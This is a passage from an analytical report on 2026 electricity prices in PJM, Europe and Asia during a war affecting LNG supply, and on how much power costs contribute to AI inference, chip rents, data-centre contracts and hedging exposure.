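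| Month | Energy cost per MWh, 2025 | Energy cost per MWh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | $71.90 | $155.39 |
| February | $48.15 | $82.05 |
| March | $39.66 | $40.38 |
| April | $43.09 | $44.02 |
| May | $34.35 | $45.27 |
| June | $50.48 | $50.49 |
| July | $62.33 | $86.90 |

Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported in March that PJM's energy costs had doubled in January and February. The war began on the last day of February. In March, April and June, when the strait was closed or barely open, costs were almost the same as a year earlier. The monthly figures imply that roughly three quarters of the increase in PJM's energy bill through July came before the war could have affected it.

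Winter Storm Fern raised electricity prices partly by raising the local price of gas. Gas plant owners told Monitoring Analytics that, for 24 to 31 January, they had arranged only about 24 percent of their fuel before the storm and had bought 69 percent a day ahead, when everyone else in the region wanted gas too. In a cold snap, pipelines fill up and gas delivered to the East Coast can cost many times the price at Henry Hub in Louisiana.

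The second way was through overloaded power lines. When a line reaches its limit, the grid operator normally asks a plant on the far side to produce more. If no plant can, PJM's pricing software lets the flow exceed the limit and applies a penalty, by default $2,000 per MWh, which feeds into local electricity prices. Such violations have the highest impact on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, where they rose from 1,865 market intervals in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026, mostly during the storm.

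Monitoring Analytics attributes 45 percent of the increase in PJM's real-time energy price in the first half of the year to these penalties, and 35 percent to fuel and related supplies. Gas alone accounts for about a fifth. The monitor also argues that PJM triggered many of the penalties by lowering the limits on its lines, typically by 5 percent, without good enough reason. It considers 94 percent of the penalties triggered this way to be wrong. If the monitor is right, part of the increase reflects a pricing rule more than a real shortage of electricity.

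The war could have affected PJM's energy price through oil, which some plants burn in very cold weather or when demand is extreme. Oil contributed $1.64 more per MWh to the price than a year earlier. The storm probably caused much of that, but even if the war had caused all of it, the war's effect through oil would be only 8 percent of the price increase.

Electricity looks expensive in two months of the war, May and July. On 26 May, power lines in Virginia's Data Center Alley were overloaded for several hours, which may explain some of May's increase. July was hot across most of the country. American power plants paid less for gas in both quarters than a year earlier, so higher fuel prices from the war are unlikely to explain either month.

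The wholesale cost of electricity also includes capacity payments, which go to power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets them at auctions held before the year in which the plants must be ready. Auction prices depend on forecast demand, so data centres can raise them before construction is finished. Capacity costs averaged $3.40 per MWh in the first two months of 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. By August 2025, more than six months before the war, they had risen to $19.07, and in July 2026 they were $18.09.

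From January to July, PJM's total wholesale cost was $116.53 per MWh, up $37 from the same months of 2025. Energy accounted for about $24 of the increase and capacity for $11. Transmission charges added only $1, although congestion on the transmission lines also raised the energy price.

Monitoring Analytics calculates that data centres, including ones that were only forecast, added $10.48 to the total through the capacity market. This figure is closer to a minimum because it leaves out whatever data centres added to energy and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026). *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from four auctions covering the years to mid-2029.

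A study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, seems to contradict this. It found that between 2015 and 2024 average retail electricity prices fell by 3.5 percent for every doubling of data centre capacity, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*. Prices fell because much of a grid's cost is fixed, so each customer's share falls when the grid sells more electricity. But the data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped. Extra demand can lower prices when a grid has spare plants and lines and raise them when it doesn't, and PJM appears to have gone from having spare capacity to lacking it.

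Data centre demand can also worsen the effect of weather, because a storm raises prices more on a grid that is already close to its limits. January's spike therefore reflected growing demand as well as the cold. When EIA (2026) tested faster demand growth than it expected, the effect on wholesale prices was relatively minor in 2026 and more evident in 2027.

IEEFA, a think tank that favours renewable energy, blames PJM's high prices on its dependence on gas and oil plants. It contrasts PJM with Texas, where more solar power and batteries helped keep prices low during record demand in July, and says PJM's prices were 70 times higher. That ratio can only describe particular hours, because PJM's energy cost averaged $87 that month and Texas's average was certainly not close to the $1 that the ratio would imply. The comparison is still useful because Texas, like PJM, has cheap gas and many data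 centres.

### Electricity prices in Europe and Asia

Outside the United States, the effect of LNG prices on wholesale electricity prices varied widely by country. The main reason is that countries differ in how often gas plants set the electricity price, which depends on their other sources of power. The shares in the table are approximate and describe the years just before the war.

| Place | Main sources of electricity | Effect of expensive LNG on the wholesale price |
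|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Gas, about 95 percent | Very strong, since almost no other plant can set the price |
| Taiwan | Gas, nearly half, then coal | Strong for generating costs, but the government controls what customers pay |
| Ireland | Gas, over 40 percent, and wind | Strong when the wind is weak |
| United Kingdom | Wind, gas and nuclear | Strong, because gas sets the price in most hours |
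| Japan | Gas and coal, about a third each | Considerable, but delayed by long contracts |
| South Korea | Nuclear, coal and gas | Considerable for generating costs, but the government controls what customers pay |
| Germany | Wind, solar, coal and some gas | Strong on still evenings, weak on windy or sunny days |
| Spain | Wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower | Weaker, because gas is often not needed |
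| Nordic countries | Hydropower, nuclear and wind | Weak, except where cables carry power to countries that burn gas |
| India | Coal, about three quarters | Weak, because gas supplies only a few percent |

The calculated $200 is a better estimate of the electricity price in an hour when a gas plant sets it than of the average price over a month. Singapore comes closest to having gas plants set the price in every hour. Even there, generators buy some of their gas by pipeline from Malaysia and Indonesia, under contracts that don't follow the daily LNG price.

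Germany has far more hours in which the price of gas hardly matters. At noon on a sunny day, solar farms can push the wholesale price to zero or below. After sunset, if the wind is weak, coal and gas plants have to replace the solar power, and the price can multiply within a few hours. The war raised prices on those evenings but had little effect on sunny afternoons. A data centre runs day and night, so the daily average price matters more to it than the spikes reported in the news.

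Japan and South Korea buy most of their LNG under long contracts that tie its price to crude oil, usually with a delay of a few months. Their average fuel cost therefore rose less abruptly than the JKM, which measures the price of individual cargoes. Replacing a missing Qatari cargo is more expensive than buying under these contracts, because the buyer has to pay the current price. The oil price is usually a poor guide to what a data centre pays for power, but these two countries are exceptions. An oil price spike in September can raise the cost of generating electricity in Tokyo the following winter, even if the gas was not shipped through Hormuz.

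In Taiwan and South Korea, state-controlled utilities buy or generate most of the electricity and sell it at government-approved prices. When fuel becomes more expensive, the utility can lose money for months or years before customers pay more. The wholesale cost can double while industrial customers pay the same price.

As with American LNG, limits on exports have protected local buyers in the Nordic countries, though on a smaller scale. During the gas crisis of 2022, southern Norway had some of its highest electricity prices ever, because cables connect it to Germany, Britain and other places that burn gas. Prices in northern Norway remained many times lower, because the lines to the south could not carry enough of its cheap hydropower.

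India's electricity supply is among the least exposed to the LNG shortage, despite Palit's warning in March about the country's data centres. Coal plants supply most of its electricity, and most of the coal comes from Indian mines. The war could still hurt India's economy badly, because the country depends on imported oil and uses LNG in industry. If the war raises power bills at Indian data centres, the more likely cause is higher international coal prices, as power plants elsewhere switch away from gas.

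## How much of the cost of an AI answer is electricity

At $200 per MWh, roughly the fuel cost of a European gas plant in October, the electricity for a short chatbot reply costs about 0.005 cents. A long session with a coding agent might use 12 cents' worth. Whether higher power prices strain anyone depends on how the cost of electricity compares with other costs, mainly chips. At $80 per MWh, electricity is a little under a tenth of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre, and a smaller share of the rent an AI lab pays for one.

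### What determines the energy per answer

A watt-hour (Wh) is a millionth of a MWh, and a 10-watt bulb uses one in six minutes. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study from Microsoft, estimate the energy of an answer with a formula. Without its term for future efficiency gains, it is:

energy per answer (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

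PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy a whole data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 percent. Tokens per second is the server's total output for all its users. The 3.6 converts kilojoules to Wh. For example, a server with eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, might draw 7.1 kW and write 2,300 tokens per second. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token reply would use 0.31 Wh.

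The formula ignores input tokens because processing them takes so little energy. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, measured the energy use of coding agents on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. With a model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), each output token took about 3.5 joules, roughly 100 times as much as a token of new input. Reusing text that the model had already processed and stored took only about 0.002 joules per token. A Wh is 3,600 joules.

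How many tokens a server produces per second depends heavily on batching, or processing many users' requests together. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues sent chat requests to a small server with two chips. Raising the rate from 1 request per second to 16 increased the server's power by only 16 percent but almost quadrupled the number of tokens it produced, so each token took less than a third of the energy. Some early estimates ignored batching, including a widely repeated 2023 figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates of this kind are 4 to 20 times too high.

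Long answers use more energy because they contain more tokens and each token takes more energy. The server keeps the whole conversation in memory while it writes, so it can fit fewer requests in a batch when answers are long. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 32-billion-parameter model on one B200 as an ordinary chatbot and with step-by-step reasoning on hard problems. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, the chip could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and each answer took 23 times as much energy.

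Larger models generally use more energy per token, but many current models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. Chung and colleagues found that an ordinary model used about 3.6 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, which had 30 billion parameters but activated only 3 billion at a time.

Newer chips usually reduce energy use too. For language models, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used a median of 35 percent less energy than the H100 when both had to respond equally fast. Individual results ranged from 82 percent less to 53 percent more. The B200 sometimes used more because several H100s working in parallel could meet a strict speed requirement more efficiently.

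### From a chat reply to a video

Google has the best evidence on short replies because it measured its own service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. That figure includes electricity for the AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, cooling and the spare machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods. Counting only the AI chips in active use, as many studies do, would have given 0.10 Wh.

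Google didn't disclose how long the prompts and answers were, which makes the figure hard to compare with others. Still, Oviedo and colleagues estimated a similar median of 0.31 Wh by simulating 10,000 queries using published speed tests of open models with more than 200 billion parameters.

The median energy per query understates the average a company pays for, because a few long answers use much more energy than the rest. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each, after allowing for idle servers and networking. At $80 per MWh, that electricity would cost $56,000 a day. If a tenth of the queries needed long answers, they would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours in total, at a cost of $136,000 a day.

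The figures above all cover inference only. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also counts a share of the energy used to develop the model, and gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a reasoning answer, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, uses 3.91 Wh. This is probably too low for very long answers, because they assumed that a server doesn't slow down any further after the first 4,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 Wh on B200s, but they counted only the chips' electricity and chose the most efficient settings for each model.

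The electricity use of coding agents is harder to estimate, because a task can take a handful of model calls or several hundred. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, he reports in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science. Using published estimates of energy per token, he calculated that his median session used about 600 Wh, with a range of 250 to 1,200 Wh.

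About 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens were stored text that the agent reread at each step, so his result depends on how much energy rereading takes. He assumed that rereading a token takes 10 percent of the energy of processing a new input token, which matches the ratio of Anthropic's prices. Measurements by Cho and colleagues imply 4 to 8 percent, so his central estimate may be somewhat high, but they measured much smaller models than Anthropic's. Anthropic has not published its own figures.

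Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied a similar method to his own logs. Couch's median session used 41 Wh, according to Hausfather, but it had 24 model calls, compared with more than a hundred in Hausfather's. The two estimates differ mostly because people use the same product differently.

Luo and colleagues measured the energy directly by giving an agent 50 programming tasks, one at a time. Their server used about 830 Wh per task, and its chips were mostly idle whenever the agent stopped to run a test. A commercial service would need much less energy for the same work because it would share each server among many users.

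Each task produced about 51,000 output tokens. Generating them would take about 13 Wh at the efficiency the same server reached with 16 chat requests per second, plus the energy the agent needed to reread its context. Cho and colleagues measured 3 to 34 Wh per task on the same set of software problems, counting only the energy used by the chips and subtracting what they use when idle.

Energy use varies even more for video. Chung and colleagues measured 7 to 322 Wh per clip, again for the chips alone. The clip that used the most energy had 129 frames, about five seconds of footage. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) compares seven open models and finds a range from 0.14 Wh to more than 415 Wh. Wan 2.1 14B used the most in that comparison, but only about 80 Wh in the tests by Chung and colleagues. The chips and the resolution can evidently affect energy use as much as the model does.

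The table converts these results into money. The American wholesale average for 2026 is close to $50 per MWh, while $80 is closer to what a large American customer pays, including delivery. The $200 price represents an hour when an expensive gas plant sets the market price in Europe or East Asia.

| Task and source | Energy | Cost at $50 per MWh | Cost at $80 per MWh | Cost at $200 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
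| Short chat reply, Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | 0.0012 cents | 0.0019 cents | 0.0048 cents |
| Short chat reply, Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | 0.0016 cents | 0.0025 cents | 0.0062 cents |
| Reasoning answer, Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | 0.02 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.08 cents |
| Short coding session, Couch | 41 Wh | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Long coding session, Skeptical Science | 600 Wh | 3 cents | 4.8 cents | 12 cents |
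| Coding task on an unshared server, Luo and colleagues | 830 Wh | 4.2 cents | 6.6 cents | 17 cents |
| Video clip, chips only, Chung and colleagues | 7 to 322 Wh | 0.04 to 1.6 cents | 0.06 to 2.6 cents | 0.14 to 6.4 cents |

A given AI task needs less energy every year. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The International Energy Agency finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are moving to video, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

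According to the IEA, electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. Major model providers' revenue grew fivefold over about the same period, so the AI industry probably spent a smaller share of its income on electricity.

### The other costs

A data centre's owner pays for chips and servers, the network that connects them, the building with its cooling and power equipment, staff, repairs, interest and electricity. Most of this money is spent before the data centre serves its first customer. Accountants spread this upfront spending over the equipment's expected useful life and call the yearly amount depreciation.

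Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX, gives an idea of the proportions. Epoch AI's directory of data centres estimates that it cost $12.9 billion and can supply its computers with 340 megawatts (MW). The calculation below assumes that:

- the whole $12.9 billion loses its value evenly over five years
- interest is 8 percent on half of that sum, which is roughly the average balance over the period
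- the computers run at full power all year, with a PUE of 1.2
- electricity costs $80 per MWh.

| Yearly cost of Colossus 1 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips, servers, network and building | $2,580 million | 76 percent |
| Interest | $516 million | 15 percent |
| Electricity | $286 million | 8.5 percent |

The electricity share would be 5.5 percent at $50 per MWh and 19 percent at $200. These numbers are rough. Spreading the whole investment over five years understates electricity's share, because the building will outlast the chips. Leaving out staff and repairs overstates it, as does assuming that the computers always run at full power.

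In March, Parikh claimed that electricity is half of a data centre's operating expenses, which is compatible with this result. If staff, repairs and other running costs at Colossus 1 came to $286 million, the same as electricity, then electricity would be half of operating expenses but only about 8 percent of total cost. Mistaking the half for a share of total cost would overstate the effect of higher electricity prices about sixfold.

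### From a power price to a cost

The electricity share, *s*, is the part of the total cost of inference that goes on electricity. It determines how much a higher power price matters:

percentage rise in cost = *s* × percentage rise in power price

The formula is exact as long as the company uses the same amount of electricity and its other costs stay the same.

If electricity makes up 8.5 percent of the yearly cost of Colossus 1, a 150 percent increase in its price, from $80 to $200 per MWh, would raise that cost by about 12.7 percent. EIA expects wholesale prices in PJM to rise by 41 percent this year, mostly for reasons other than the war. If the same data centre were in PJM and bought all its power at prices that rose that much, it would cost about 3.5 percent more to run.

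Electricity's share of the total cost rises with the price of power. After the increase to $200, electricity would make up 19 percent of the cost of Colossus 1, so a further 10 percent rise in the power price would add 1.9 percent to the total. The same percentage rise from $80 would have added less than 0.9 percent.

### Renting an H100

In April, Epoch AI compared the cost of electricity for an H100 with the rent the chip could earn. At American prices, the electricity cost about $1,000 a year. The rent was about $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year, so electricity was at most 7 percent of the rent.

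The $1,000 is easy to reproduce. According to Oviedo and colleagues, a server with eight H100s has a maximum power of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. With 12 percent more for cooling and other overheads, each chip uses 12.5 MWh a year at full power. That costs $1,000 at $80 per MWh and $2,500 at $200. Servers average about 70 percent of their maximum power during inference, so the real bill should be lower.

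An H100 rented out at $2 an hour for every hour of the year would bring in $17,520. A chip's rent can change a lot within a year as newer chips arrive and demand rises or falls, so the table also includes a lower and a higher rent.

| H100 rent per hour | Electricity as a share of rent at $50 per MWh | At $80 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 percent | 11 percent | 29 percent |
| $2 | 4 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent |
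| $3 | 2 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent |

If the price of electricity rises from $80 to $200 per megawatt-hour, running a chip costs $1,500 more a year, or 17 cents more an hour. An owner who rents the chip out for $2 an hour would have to raise the rent by 8.6 percent to recover the full increase.

In June 2026, Google signed a contract to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceX's stock market listing filing, which the investment newsletter robonomics quotes in *SpaceX*. This comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour. The newsletter believes that most of the chips are GB200s or GB300s, which are newer and much faster than the H100 but also use more power.

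The newsletter's estimates imply a total of roughly 250 MW, or about 2.3 kW per chip. At $80 per MWh, electricity for each chip would cost about $1,600 a year, or 1.6 percent of the roughly $100,000 Google pays in rent. At $200 per MWh, it would be 4 percent. Computing capacity was so expensive in 2026 that electricity was a smaller share of the cost in new contracts than Epoch AI's example suggests.

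### What Anthropic pays SpaceX

Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX. It paid $1.25 billion a month for capacity that used 300 MW, according to *AI companies seek solutions to avoid raising electricity prices*, by Crooks of Wood Mackenzie. Crooks estimated that electricity would be at most about 5 percent of that price, even though the data center, Colossus, relied on fairly expensive gas turbines.

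On these figures, 5 percent is a generous upper limit. A 300 MW load uses 219,000 MWh in an average month, which costs $17.5 million at $80 per MWh, or 1.4 percent of the fee. The price would have to be $285 per MWh for electricity to reach 5 percent of the fee, or $62.5 million. That is about ten times the cost per MWh of fuel for a gas turbine at this summer's Henry Hub price.

But the 300 MW and the $1.25 billion cover different amounts of computing. On 6 May the two companies announced a deal for all of Colossus 1, with "more than 300 megawatts" and over 220,000 chips (Quartz, 2026). According to SpaceX's 20 May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the monthly fee covers capacity at both Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. An amended filing, quoted by robonomics, gives the total as about 325,000 chips.

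The newsletter estimates that these chips need about 590 MW, including cooling. The table repeats the calculation with that figure.

| Power price per MWh | Electricity as a share of Anthropic's fee, at 300 MW | At 590 MW |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.9 percent | 1.7 percent |
| $80 | 1.4 percent | 2.8 percent |
| $200 | 3.5 percent | 6.9 percent |

Crooks's 5 percent limit therefore holds as long as the power costs less than about $145 per MWh, which is likely in Tennessee because American gas is cheap. It would not hold for the same contract where power cost $200 per MWh.

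The filing confirms that Anthropic pays SpaceX the fee through May 2029, with a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totals the payments over three years, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. In the amended filing, this right begins only after the first three months.

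The contract also offers a rough check on the rent of an H100. Anthropic pays a little over $5 per chip-hour on average. The newsletter assumes that about 200,000 of the chips are H100s or the similar H200s, and that the other 125,000 are newer. If the newer chips rent for $10 an hour, the older ones rent for $2.30. The result is sensitive to the guess about the newer chips, since a rent of $9 for them would raise it to $2.90 and a rent of $11.50 would lower it to $1.40. But $2 an hour is a plausible rent for an H100 in mid-2026.

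### Why the share of the price is smaller than the share of the cost

The rent that a lab pays includes the owner's profit. Electricity is therefore a smaller share of the rent than of the owner's cost:

share of cost = share of price ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The difference between price and cost seems to be large at SpaceX. Anthropic pays an average of about $46,000 per chip per year. At that rate, all 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 would bring in about $10.2 billion a year, three times the estimated yearly cost of $3.4 billion. Electricity would be 2.8 percent of the price but 8.5 percent of the cost. The older chips at Colossus 1 probably earn less than the average, so the real gap is likely smaller.

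The contract determines who pays for a rise in electricity prices. If the owner can't raise the rent, it bears the whole increase, and electricity's share of its costs determines how much its expenses rise. If the owner can pass the increase on, the lab's rent rises by a smaller percentage than the owner's expenses, because much of the rent pays for other things.

Electricity is an even smaller share of what customers pay, because token prices also have to cover the lab's research and staff. Hunner (2026) cites Couch's estimate that a full day of coding with Claude Code uses about 1,300 Wh, which costs about 10 cents at $80 per MWh. In a 20 January post, Willison (2026) puts the list price of the same tokens at $15 to $20, so electricity accounts for about 0.6 percent of it. Couch's estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, but the share would still be under 2 percent.

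The table applies the sensitivity formula to each of these shares. In every row after the first, the last column shows the price increase that would exactly cover the seller's extra electricity cost.

| What electricity is a share of | Share at $80 per MWh | Increase if power goes from $80 to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's yearly cost at Colossus 1 | 8.5 percent | 12.7 percent |
| The rent of an H100 at $2 an hour | 5.7 percent | 8.6 percent |
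| Anthropic's fee to SpaceX, at 590 MW | 2.8 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Google's fee to SpaceX | 1.6 percent | 2.4 percent |
| The list price of Couch's tokens | 0.6 percent | 0.9 percent |

Beaufils told businesses to prepare for the cost of computing to double or triple. On any of these figures, electricity could not cause that increase. Even for the owner of Colossus 1, for whom electricity is the highest share of the total cost, the price of power would have to rise almost thirteenfold to double that total.

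### Older chips

Electricity becomes a larger share of the cost as chips age. The investment in Colossus 1 was about $47,000 for each H100's worth of computing, or $9,300 a year over five years, while the electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year. Once the owner has written off the whole investment, only the running costs remain in the accounts, and electricity would be half of those, based on Parikh's figure.

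A rise from $80 to $200 per MWh would then add 75 percent to the cost of an answer from that chip. Running the chip would cost $3,500 a year instead of $2,000. That is still much less than a new chip with the same computing power, which would cost more than $10,000 a year even at $80 per MWh.

The owner's income from an old chip also falls. A B200 typically needs about a third less electricity than an H100 for the same tokens, and it produces them faster, so customers won't pay as much for time on an H100 once newer chips are plentiful. If the rent fell to 50 cents an hour, electricity at $80 per MWh would take 23 percent of it. A company that rents out old chips is therefore more sensitive to power prices than one that rents out new ones, even though its equipment is paid off.

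### When it would pay to switch chips off

Depreciation doesn't matter for this decision, because the owner can't get the purchase price back by turning the chip off. Switching off saves money only if the electricity costs more than the chip earns. The price at which this happens is:

break-even power price = hourly rent ÷ electricity used per hour

An H100 uses up to 1.43 kWh in an hour, including cooling. If it rents for $2 an hour, the break-even electricity price is about $1,400 per MWh, which supports Epoch AI's view that existing data centres would keep running. Including repairs and other costs that stop when the chip is switched off would lower the break-even price a little.

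The fee for the chips that Anthropic rents would cover electricity at up to about $2,900 per MWh, and the fee for Google's would cover it at up to about $5,000. With electricity at $200 per MWh, an H100 would be worth switching off only if it earned less than about 29 cents an hour.

Wholesale prices occasionally pass $1,400 per MWh for an hour or less. At $2,000, PJM's default penalty for an overloaded line, an H100 uses $2.86 worth of electricity an hour. An owner who paid the hourly wholesale price could save money by pausing the chip until the price fell, if its customers could wait for their answers.

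Limiting the power of the chips can save little energy, or even increase the energy used per token. Luo and colleagues tested this on a server with two chips. A limit of 400 watts per chip did not slow reasoning answers, but the chips had been using only about 420 watts each without it. At 300 watts, the server generated about a third as many tokens per second and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400. For chat requests arriving at four per second, the 300-watt limit reduced energy per token by only 4 percent.

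## Who pays when the price of power rises: contracts, hedges and own power plants

If electricity cost $200 per MWh instead of $80, the bill for a data centre like Colossus 1 would rise by about $430 million a year. The owner might pay all of that or almost none. Up to five contracts connect a power plant to the person typing a question, and each one either stops the increase or passes it along. They run from generator to utility, utility to data centre owner, owner to cloud company, cloud company to AI lab, and lab to customer.

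| Contract | Who bears a price rise at first | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility tariff with a fuel clause | The utility | When the regulator next resets the fuel charge, and customers start paying |
| Fixed-price power purchase agreement | The generator, which misses out on the higher market price | When the agreement ends |
| Financial hedge | The other party to the hedge | When the hedge ends |
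| Colocation lease with pass-through | The tenant, once the landlord's own price rises | It doesn't |
| Fixed-price computing contract | The company that supplies the chips | At renewal or renegotiation |
| On-site gas turbines | Whoever buys the gas | It doesn't, unless the buyer has fixed the gas price |

### Buying from a utility

Many American data centres buy power from a regulated utility at rates that a state commission approves. Base rates pay for power plants, lines and staff. A fuel clause lets the utility charge separately for fuel, so its customers bear the risk of higher gas prices.

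Dominion Energy, which supplies most of northern Virginia's data centres, has a legal right to recover all its prudently incurred fuel costs from customers, according to an order by the Virginia State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. Dominion's fuel charge covers the fuel costs it expects, plus or minus a correction for having collected too little or too much in the past.

Suppose a utility charges $30 per MWh for fuel but spends $36. If it expects to spend $36 again the next year, it charges $42 that year to recover the $6 shortfall. The charge falls to $36 a year later. A data centre therefore pays nothing extra at first, then more than the current cost of the fuel. If the shortfall is very large, Virginia can let the utility issue bonds to cover it, which customers repay through a charge on their bills.

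The word "prudently" gives customers some protection. A law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires utilities to list the hours in which they committed coal and oil plants to run regardless of the market price, with the operating costs and the reasons. The commission can use this information to judge whether customers should pay for the fuel.

### Fixing the price in advance

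A power purchase agreement is a long contract to buy electricity from a particular generator, usually at a fixed or indexed price. Wind, solar and nuclear plants suit fixed prices because their costs hardly depend on gas. The owner of a gas plant would lose money on a fixed price if gas became more expensive, so the owner often ties the electricity price to the price of gas or has the buyer supply the fuel.

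Microsoft's 20-year agreement to buy nuclear power from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known example in AI. The plant's owner, Constellation, was still planning to restart the reactor in 2027, although Beaufils wrote in Power Magazine in March that Microsoft had "reopened" the plant. The agreement therefore could not protect Microsoft from rising power prices in the first months of the war. The companies have not published the price they agreed, but they have little reason to link it to the price of gas, because the plant is nuclear.

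A fixed price can also turn out to be too high. EIA expects wholesale prices in the American Northwest to fall 23 percent this year, and a buyer who fixed a price there before 2026 would miss that fall. An agreement with a wind farm also leaves the buyer short of power on still days, when gas plants are more likely to set the market price.

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns investors about these limits. The neocloud uses power purchase agreements to hedge against price changes, but says there is "no guarantee that they will work as intended". It also expects to sign long power contracts for new sites before those sites have customers. If the customers don't come, CoreWeave will owe money for power it can't earn anything from.

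A financial hedge gives the same protection without any delivery of electricity. Two parties agree on a price and settle the difference from the market price:

payment to the buyer = (market price − agreed price) × MWh covered

If the agreed price is $80 per MWh and the market price is $200, a data centre that uses 100,000 MWh pays $20 million for its power and receives $12 million from the hedge. If the market price falls to $50, it pays $5 million for power and $3 million to the other party. Its net cost is $8 million either way. Many technology companies' agreements with American wind and solar farms work like this, because the farm and the data centre are on different grids.

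Equinix, a large data centre operator, uses only physical hedges. In its annual report for 2025, Equinix lists contracts to buy power at fixed prices in parts of 21 countries, including Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and says it uses no other financial instruments against commodity prices. However, some of its multi-year power commitments have variable prices or no minimum volume, according to Equinix's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

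### From the landlord to the AI customer

Equinix's main business is colocation, which means renting out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Under a pass-through clause, the tenant pays what the power costs the landlord. In its 2024 results, Equinix gave a revenue growth rate that excluded the effect of power pass-through, because a change in power prices can change revenue even if the company rents out the same amount of space.

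Pass-through makes the landlord's profit margin slightly misleading. If a company earns $25 on $100 of revenue and then bills tenants for another $5 of power at cost, it still earns $25, but its margin falls from 25 percent to 23.8 percent.

Equinix must sometimes commit to buying power before a data centre is fully operational, which increases the risk that it can't pass the cost on to tenants, according to its second-quarter report (*Form 10-Q*, 2026).

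When a lab rents computing at a fixed price, its supplier bears the risk of higher power prices. Anthropic pays SpaceX a flat monthly fee, so a higher gas bill for the turbines in Tennessee would reduce SpaceX's profit. SpaceX could demand a higher fee by threatening to end the contract, which it can do on 90 days' notice, but it would be unlikely to do so over electricity alone.

The last contract is between the lab and its customers. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, and businesses that buy tokens pay a list price. The lab can change the list price much faster than it can renegotiate a data centre lease, but electricity is such a small part of that price that the lab would have little to pass on.

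### A formula for exposure

A company's exposure to power prices depends on its contracts as well as on how much electricity it uses:

exposure = electricity share × percentage rise in power price × unhedged part × part not passed on

The result is the increase in the company's total costs that it has to absorb. To see how much that hurts, compare it with the profit margin, the share of revenue that the company keeps as profit:

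share of profit lost = exposure × (1 − margin) ÷ margin

Two hypothetical firms each have $1 billion of revenue and $900 million of costs, including a $90 million power bill. Electricity is therefore 10 percent of their costs, and their profit margin is 10 percent of revenue. The market price of power then rises by 50 percent and stays there for three years.

Firm A sells computing at fixed prices, so it can't pass higher power costs on to its customers. It has hedged 90 percent of its power for the first year, 50 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third. Firm B has no hedges, but its leases pass 90 percent of any increase in power costs on to tenants.

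| Year | Extra cost to Firm A | Extra cost to Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 2 | $22.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 3 | $40.5 million | $4.5 million |

In the first year, both firms have an exposure of 0.5 percent and lose 4.5 percent of their profit. By the third year, Firm A loses 40.5 percent of its profit. Firm B's tenants pay an extra $40.5 million every year. Some of them may leave, which the formula does not account for. A firm with neither hedges nor pass-through would lose $45 million a year from the start.

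Equinix's accounts give a rough upper limit on what a rise in power prices could cost a real company. In the second quarter of 2026, it had operating income of $665 million on revenue of $2,625 million, a margin of 25 percent. Its cost of revenues was $1,230 million. If all of that were electricity and a tenth of it were unhedged, a 50 percent price rise would cost Equinix $61.5 million, or about 9 percent of operating income, before it billed tenants for any of the increase. The true figure would be much lower because cost of revenues includes many things besides electricity.

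### What happens when hedges expire

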